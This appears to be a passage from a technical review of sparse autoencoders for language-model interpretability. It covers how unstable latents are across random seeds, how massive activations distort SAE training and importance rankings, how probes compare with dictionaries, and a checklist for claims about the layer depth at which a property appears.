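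The random starting values of an SAE affect which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched each latent with its closest counterpart. They counted a latent as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both its encoder weights and its direction. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. The share fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and it was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers.

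A latent with a convincing description can still have this problem. One latent was described as responding to articles and similar words in legal language, and the description scored 0.91 out of 1. But its match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable latents were mostly about the surface of the text. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of their descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Instability generally falls with depth in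 GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but not in some Pythia models.

Some of the word-piece latents reported from lower layers may therefore be absent from the next training run. The broad trend could still hold, since another run might have different word-piece latents in their place. A claim that a particular latent first appears at layer 4 is much less likely to hold.

Even the unstable latents are not pure noise, because together they span nearly the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differ. A linear probe can use any direction in that subspace, so these differences don't affect it. Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which descriptions fail to do. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues again found latents with high-scoring descriptions, but few of them reappeared with another seed.

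Changing the type of SAE can reduce the problem. With a similar number of active latents, the basic SAE with a penalty on activations had only 0.3% unstable latents, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Sharing a seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they otherwise would. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope, the published collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Latents that match between neighbouring layers of Gemma may do so partly for that reason.

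### Massive activations

The very large activations that Li and Subramani reported suggested that a few coordinates might dominate what an SAE learns. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this happens in several models. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They cause the first principal component to account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

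TopK training does not determine how the latents rebuild that direction. In two dimensions, if the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and the vector is $(6, 0)$, one latent along $(1, 0)$ with an activation of 6 rebuilds the vector. Two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with an activation of 5, also give $(6, 0)$, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the larger total activation, so different seeds produce different combinations. Removing the second of these two latents leaves $(3, 4)$, with a large vertical error that the model never produced, which makes the latent look very important.

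Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when each is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Researchers often use this kind of ranking to decide which latents to study.

The usual measure of reconstruction suffers too. If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, the share of variance left unexplained (FVU) is

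$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where "content" means everything outside that direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content unexplained.

A dominant direction can make an SAE's error appear to change with depth even when the SAE captures the remaining variance equally well at every layer. In Pythia-1.4B, this direction accounts for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last. If an SAE left 14% of the remaining variance unexplained at every layer, the reported error would be about 0.8% at layer 12 and 12.5% at layer 23. The top-ranked latents were also less stable at layer 12, where only 8% of the top 50 reappeared with another seed, compared with 96% at layer 23.

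To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output, which raised the 8% at layer 12 to 92%. For an existing dictionary, excluding from the ranking any latents that partly align with the direction has a similar effect. They tested the new ranking on subject–verb agreement by changing five of the top 50 latents to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B but reached only 9.0% in GPT-2. The remedy mainly changes which latents rank highest, and only 44–68% of the latents in the whole dictionary still reappear.

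The existing linguistic results are probably less affected than these numbers suggest. Gemma 2 showed no such reversal, and its success on the agreement test stayed at 64–65% with or without the correction. In published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the total error.

### What each method does better

A dictionary can split a label such as "plural" into parts, as Solinsky and Pakhomov's did. It can also reveal patterns that no annotation scheme lists, such as the biography openings that Yun and colleagues found.

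Training without labels also helps when the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels as wrong. A logistic regression on the raw vectors exposed similar errors and was about as accurate overall as the latent on the corrected labels. But the single latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the regression, with its thousands of weights, had learned some of the mistakes.

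Probes have an advantage over sparse dictionaries when the property of interest is already specified. A probe's score has a fixed meaning, the same labelled examples can be used at every layer, and a control task or an untrained model provides a baseline. In Chanin and colleagues' comparison on first letters, for example, no Gemma SAE had latents that matched the linear probe. A probe can establish where a property is recoverable, and a dictionary can then help identify the features that the probe combines.

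### Checks for a claim about depth

The known failures suggest what a researcher should do before claiming that a property's latents belong to a certain depth.

1. Train several SAEs per layer with different seeds, and check that both the latents and the depth profile reappear.
2. Vary the dictionary size and the number of active latents at every layer. A peak that moves with these settings belongs to the SAE.
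3. Measure on annotated text how many cases a latent misses, as well as how many of its activations are correct. Then add further latents until the score stops rising, which reveals splitting and some absorption.
4. Repeat the analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model, and look for a difference in the trend as well as in the average score.
5. Report reconstruction error outside the dominant direction, and exclude latents that partly align with it from any ranking by importance.
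6. Run a linear probe on the raw vectors and on the SAE's reconstructions, with the same examples. If the raw score is flat while the number of latents rises, the dictionary is dividing the same information differently. If only the score on the reconstructions changes, the SAE is losing information at some layers.
7. For a claim that the model uses the property at that depth, intervene on the whole group of latents, including any that have absorbed it, and compare the damage with that from equally active latents at the same layer.
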